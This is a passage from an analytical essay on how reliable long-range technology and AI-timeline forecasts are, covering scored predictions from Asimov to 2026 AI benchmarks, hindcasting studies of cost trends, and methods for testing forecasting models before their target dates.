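Karnofsky and Luu also judge track records by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people's less obvious predictions come true often enough to deserve attention. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, though he expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky argues that if forecasts of transformative AI are even that reliable, people should take them seriously. Luu wants to know whose methods to trust, and a forecaster who sounds certain but is wrong nine times in ten fails by that standard.

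About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known futurist book of 1967, proved accurate. Muehlhauser judged the forecasts grossly overconfident because he took them to have been made with 90–95% confidence. Karnofsky accepts that, but thinks being right 45% of the time about interesting questions is respectable.

Luu found that the people with better records knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right on about half of nine predictions he made in 2004. Luu admits that picking Yegge from memory could bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years.

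Karnofsky's conclusion is more modest than Luu's, and the evidence supports it better. But most of the predictions Arb graded had no clear date, so Arb filled in each writer's average horizon. The scores therefore measure whether the writers foresaw a technology. They are weak evidence of how well the writers could predict its timing, which is what most of the argument over AI timelines is about.

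### A model that has matched the data for decades

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* quotes the book's conclusion that, if trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

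*The Limits to Growth* did not predict a collapse by 2000, though many people believe it did. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the book's scenarios with data for 1970–2000. The data matched the "standard run", in which the global system collapses around the middle of the 21st century. They did not match scenarios in which people adopt better technology in all areas or stabilising policies. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) found that the standard run still fitted.

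In a later comparison, two scenarios fitted better than the standard run, including a technology scenario of the kind that Turner had found to fit poorly. One of these scenarios projects a sharp decline and the other a moderate one.

The ranking is unstable because several of the model's quantities differ significantly between scenarios only after 2020. Until then, every scenario mostly shows growth, as would a model with no collapse. The collapse comes from still-untested assumptions about what happens once resources run short or pollution builds up. Von Foerster's curve also stayed close to the real population for 40 years. The 1972 model's good fit is a reason not to dismiss it, but it is very weak evidence for a mid-century collapse.

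### Predictions of human-level AI

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, conclude that most attempts to forecast AI progress have not been very effective. The paper relies on work by Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked similar to non-experts'.

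If people in every decade expect AI in about 20 years, their dates can't depend much on the state of the technology. The latest such date could still be right, but only by luck, since the same habit will produce a correct forecast about 20 years before AI arrives.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the targets were too loosely defined, and point to chess as an exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess players and programs share one rating scale, so the forecast had a known numerical threshold, which AGI forecasts lack.

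Surveys of experts can't be scored yet either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys since 1972 that asked when human-level AI would arrive, and every combined forecast was for a date after 2030.

Researchers' forecasts have since changed a lot. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 49 researchers the same question they had answered in 2016. The group's even-odds date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. Yet researchers in 2019 expected many nearer-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, such as AI writing a bestselling novel by 2034 instead of 2059. In the 2023 survey, according to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 13 years earlier than a year before. At least one of those two forecasts was poorly informed, unless the events of one year justified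 a 13-year change.

### What forecasters missed in 2025 and 2026

Some shorter-range forecasts can now be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters also underestimated spending on training. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

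The institute now also runs LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer questions about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and others with what happened. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table, are tests of difficult mathematics and programming, respectively.

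| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
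| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2054 date is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

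According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. That error is small for a six-month forecast, but a threefold delay would move a five-year forecast of AGI from 2031 to 2041.

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

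Todd gives two reasons for his missed forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how much test scores would rise. When a score has gone from 2% to 4%, steady progress on a logarithmic scale will later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%.

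### Would a model have done better?

Mullins's audit can't be used to compare models with experts, because the two forecast different things. The 80% time horizon allows a rough comparison on a single question. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026. The two curves behind *AI 2027* gave 5.4 and 12 hours for the end of November. The real figure is probably between 7 and 10 hours, so both curves were proportionally closer than most of the human forecasters.

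That success depended on the modellers' choice of the faster trend, which was a matter of judgement. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Extending that at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months gives a little over two hours by the end of 2026, which is worse than most people's guesses.

Cotra's model also has a mixed record compared with human forecasters. She correctly predicted more spending on training than the tournament's forecasters did, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

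These few cases suggest that a model helps when it keeps a forecaster from discounting a measured trend that seems too fast to be true. Forecasters without a model tend to lower their forecasts towards what feels normal, as Todd did. That was a mistake in recent years, but it would have been right for anyone using von Foerster's equation after 1968.

### Who looks good afterwards

People remember successful predictions and forget the rest. Kott and Perconti mention that in 2014 the press widely described Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate. Arb graded all the Asimov predictions it could find, and fewer than half were right. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets only 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

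Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Old forecasts also rarely state a probability, which readers need to judge a forecaster's record. Being right half the time is a good result for a forecaster who claimed to be 50% sure, but a bad one if he claimed 90%.

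The recent AI questions are precise, but they aren't independent. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly for largely the same reasons, so anyone who expected fast progress was right about most of them at once. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average score on them is about as informative as the score on

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.7, an invented but plausible figure, that comes to 1.4. Todd's comparison is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated these 18 months. It is much weaker evidence that the same bullish forecasters have better judgement, or that they'll be right about the next 18. Someone who always bet on rapid change would have done well on Todd's questions and badly on Kurzweil's list for 2019.

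Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems. His questions were precise, the experts gave probabilities, and he knew how well random guessing would do. The experts' probabilities differed from how often events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. Tetlock has said that expert accuracy declines towards chance by five years, but Muehlhauser notes that the measured decline was smaller than he had expected. The results offer some hope for forecasts of a few years, but AGI has no history of similar cases to learn from, as political questions usually do.

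AI forecasting has no record like Tetlock's. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. New questions will help, but AI systems often reach the maximum score on a benchmark within two years of its release. For example, Todd's forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 was nearly out of date by September 2026.

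Even many questions that resolve soon would test only forecasts of short-term progress. AGI can first arrive only once, so that one event will settle every forecast of its date. A forecaster who named the right year would have one success, which would not be enough to show whether the method was sound.

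## How to test a projection before its date arrives

Readers can test the models behind AGI forecasts before AGI arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts to rate research questions about AI forecasting, and the experts gave the highest importance score, 4.62 out of 5, to the question of how to validate forecasts. They thought it would be much harder to find out how well long-term forecasting can work, and rated that question the least feasible on the list.

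### Hiding the later data

A hindcast lets a forecaster make hundreds of forecasts and score them immediately. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, using 10 to 39 years of annual costs for each. They hid all the costs after a given year, fitted six proposed laws of progress to the earlier costs, forecast the hidden ones, and repeated the process from other years.

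Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, gave the best forecasts. A general version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. A third law combined the two and fitted the past well, but it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final ranking. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a method's average accuracy is a weak guide to its accuracy on any one technology.

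In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large the errors in cost forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their method assumes that the average yearly change over the last few years will continue from the latest cost. Using six yearly costs at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

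They treat progress as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks add up, because each year's cost starts from the last one. The average squared error is then

(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record, which is one fewer than the number of yearly points. The formula works with logarithms and measures errors in units of the yearly noise, which is how much the yearly change typically varies around the trend. The *τ* comes from shocks after the forecast date. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the noise from the same few points.

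A series with six yearly points has five changes, so the fraction is 4/2, or 2. Two years ahead, the average squared error is 2 × (2 + 4/5) = 5.6. Its square root, the typical error, is about 2.4 times the yearly noise. Six years ahead, the average squared error is 2 × (6 + 36/5) = 26.4, and the typical error is 5.1 times the noise. The table compares these errors with those for longer records.

| Length of record | Typical error two years ahead | Typical error six years ahead |
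|---|---|---|
| 6 yearly points | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 16 yearly points | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The typical errors should therefore be about 1.4 times the figures in the table.

Suppose a measure of AI triples every year on average, with yearly noise of a factor of 1.3. Six years ahead, the corrected typical error is about 7.3 times the noise on a log scale, or a factor of 1.3^7.3, which is nearly 7. The measure grows by a factor of 7 in about a year and nine months, so a projected date six years away would typically be too early or too late by about that much. METR's record was not much longer than six years when it published its time-horizon trend. This calculation does not include any error in the threshold.

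Hindcasting is useful mainly because it lets a forecaster attach a tested probability to a projection. For example, the price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond could estimate about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Their results may still make extrapolation look better than it is. They dropped 13 technologies after looking at the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. They also found that faster progress tends to be noisier. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their collection, fell by a factor of about 2.3 each year. METR's time horizon has grown about 3.3-fold a year even at its long-run pace, which is outside the range these hindcasts cover.

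### Do complicated models forecast better?

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method did about as well or better in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had 27% more error on average.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, however many variables it has. METR's model, with 8 parameters, and the AI Futures Project's, with 33, could therefore both be simple or both not be. Splitting AI progress into compute and algorithms also counts as simple, and Green and Armstrong recommend such splits when there are good data on each part. Mistakes are easier to find in a simple method. Armstrong once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid a lot for a model of its advertising,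 and none of them could explain how the model worked, even though the seller ran courses on it.

The 27% is a rough figure. Green and Armstrong judged for themselves which methods were simple, and they call their assessments crude because the studies define simplicity differently.

Later evidence is more favourable to complexity. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's sales over 28 days. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best of the organisers' simple benchmarks, but the five winners beat it by more than 20%. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues see this as a challenge to four decades of advice to keep methods simple. Another 257 teams had built a method that would have beaten the benchmark but entered a worse one, probably because scores on earlier data misled them. Someone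 who tests many models on past data and keeps the best can easily make the same mistake.

The contest gave each team more than five years of daily data on 42,840 series. People who forecast AI progress have only a few short series, so they have to guess many of the parameters in a model that has dozens, which is a good reason to prefer a simple one.

The 2015 review is less useful for deciding whether AI progress will speed itself up. Many of its comparisons concern sales, economic indicators or passenger numbers over a few months or years. One of the strongest simple methods in those comparisons is to forecast no change, which would have failed badly for AI since 2019. Green and Armstrong also recommend damping, or gradually flattening, a trend when its future is uncertain. If AI speeds up its own development, damping will move the forecast in the wrong direction. A simple model can include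 feedback, as Roodman's equation does in a single line. The review supports modeling feedback as simply as possible, but it doesn't justify leaving it out.

### Changing the curve and the connections

Brundage argued in 2015 that researchers should test different structures for models of AI progress as well as different parameters. The toy model, which assumes that AGI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's level, shows why. The table gives the time to AGI under several assumptions, with yearly gains in orders of magnitude.

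| Assumption about growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Always eightfold a year | 6.6 |
| Always tenfold a year | 6.0 |
| Always twelvefold a year | 5.6 |
| Tenfold at first, each yearly gain 10% larger than the last | 4.9 |
| Tenfold at first, each yearly gain 10% smaller than the last | 8.7 |
| Tenfold at first, each yearly gain 20% smaller than the last | Never |

The choice of curve moves the date from under five years to never, whereas the different growth rates move it by only about half a year. If each gain is 20% smaller than the last, the gains never total more than five orders of magnitude. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the growth rate would miss the larger effect of the curve.

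As with METR's trend, these curves are hard to tell apart using early data. After three years, steady growth gives a 1,000-fold increase, and the curve whose gains shrink by 10% each year gives about 510-fold. A three-year projection from six yearly points, with noise of a factor of 1.3, is typically wrong by a factor of more than two. That error is larger than the gap between the curves, even though the slower curve reaches AGI almost three years later.

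A modeller should also change how the quantities are connected. If total production of a device doubles every two years while its cost falls by 20%, the rules "20% every two years" and "20% per doubling" fit the record equally well. If factories then cut their output, the first rule still forecasts the same fall in cost, but the second forecasts a slower one. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which is why Moore's law, based on time, and Wright's law, based on production, performed almost equally well. Training compute has likewise grown almost every year since 2010, so a hindcast can't show how fast AI would improve if compute stalled. A modeller can at least run the projection once with progress tied to time and once with it tied to compute, and publish both dates.

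Another test is to change the latest measurements by an absurd amount and see whether the projected date moves, as in the fifteen-nanosecond test of *AI 2027*'s simulation. Outsiders can do this with any model whose code is public, but Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or look for coding errors.

Comparing a model with a deliberately simple one shows whether its extra parts improve its forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of a trend depends only on the first and last points of the record. A line drawn this way from GPT-2's two-second time horizon to o1's 40 minutes gives a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's fit to all its models. A simulation should forecast data its author hadn't seen more accurately than that line does. Both curves behind *AI 2027* have so far been more accurate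 than the seven-month trend, but the exponential curve has done about as well as the superexponential one, so assuming that doublings keep getting easier has not yet improved the forecast.

### Writing down what would count against the model

Brundage also complained that theories of AI progress are rarely specific enough to test. Before the data come in, a forecaster can fix this by writing down a measure, a date and a result that would count against the model. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI finishing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. The software milestone is easier to score, because people can disagree about what counts as half of AI research.

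A milestone helps to decide between rival models only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose one model gives it an 80% chance by a certain date and another gives it 40%. If it happens by then, the odds in favour of the first model double, since 80/40 is 2. If it doesn't, they fall to a third of what they were, since 20/60 is 1/3. The AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's November 2026 figures implied. If those figures are right, the odds in favour of a rival that had given it 20% would have risen more than fivefold over it.

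The end of 2027 offers a clear test of the exponential and superexponential curves. Without AI's effect on research, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about a week of work by then, and the superexponential curve gives about nine months. A forecaster could write down now that a horizon shorter than roughly six weeks, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would count against the superexponential curve. A longer horizon would be harder to interpret, because AI-assisted research could also lift the exponential curve past six weeks.

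It is better to record how far off a prediction was than to mark it only right or wrong. A projection whose milestone arrives two months late is much more accurate than one whose milestone still shows no sign of arriving.

### Right inputs and a wrong date

A model can pass every test of its inputs and still give the wrong date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as predicted, but AGI needs a billion times today's level instead of a million, AGI will arrive in nine years instead of six. Moravec's projection failed in a similar way, since the cheap hardware he predicted arrived on time but without human-level AI.

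A model can also get the date right with the wrong inputs. Fourfold annual growth closes a 4,000-fold gap in about six years, and so does tenfold growth with a million-fold gap. If the true figures were fourfold and 4,000, a modeller who assumed tenfold and a million would still predict the right date. Checking each input separately, as Crox did with Davidson's growth rates, would reveal the error in the growth rate years before that date.

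Some hindcasts test only part of a forecast. The hindcasts in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assume that the forecaster knows future production. This is a fair way to test the link between production and cost, but a real forecaster has to predict production too. Likewise, a hindcast that uses the compute AI companies actually bought can't show whether the modeller would have misjudged their spending, as Moravec did.

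The same gap between inputs and results affects forecasts of automated research. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could do a growing share of research without speeding up progress, because the extra help may be needed just to maintain the current pace. A model that predicts both more automation and faster progress therefore needs a separate milestone for each.

### One history and a short record

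Farmer and Lafond could pool thousands of forecasts from 53 technologies, but AI has only one history. A series with one point a year from 2019 to 2026 has eight points. Hindcasting from six points at a time gives just three forecasts, two for one year ahead and one for two years ahead. They overlap, so they are not independent tests. Using every new model instead of one point a year would give more forecasts, but they would still cover the same few years.

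A benchmark can also stop measuring progress once models score near its maximum. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Those later scores can't show whether a forecast of rapid progress after 2023 or a forecast of almost none was right. Anyone who sets a milestone for 2028 should therefore name a second measure in case models reach the top of the first before then.

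Past data also can't test a feedback that has barely operated. Suppose AI made research 3% faster in 2023. A model that doubles this effect gives 6%, and yearly noise would easily hide the difference. Once AI makes research twice as fast, doubling the effect makes it three times as fast. Two models can therefore give similar results for every year up to 2024 and differ widely for 2028. METR's measurements at Anthropic may come from the first period in which the effect is large enough to see, but they cover one company for about a year, and AI's help may not be the only cause of the speed-up.
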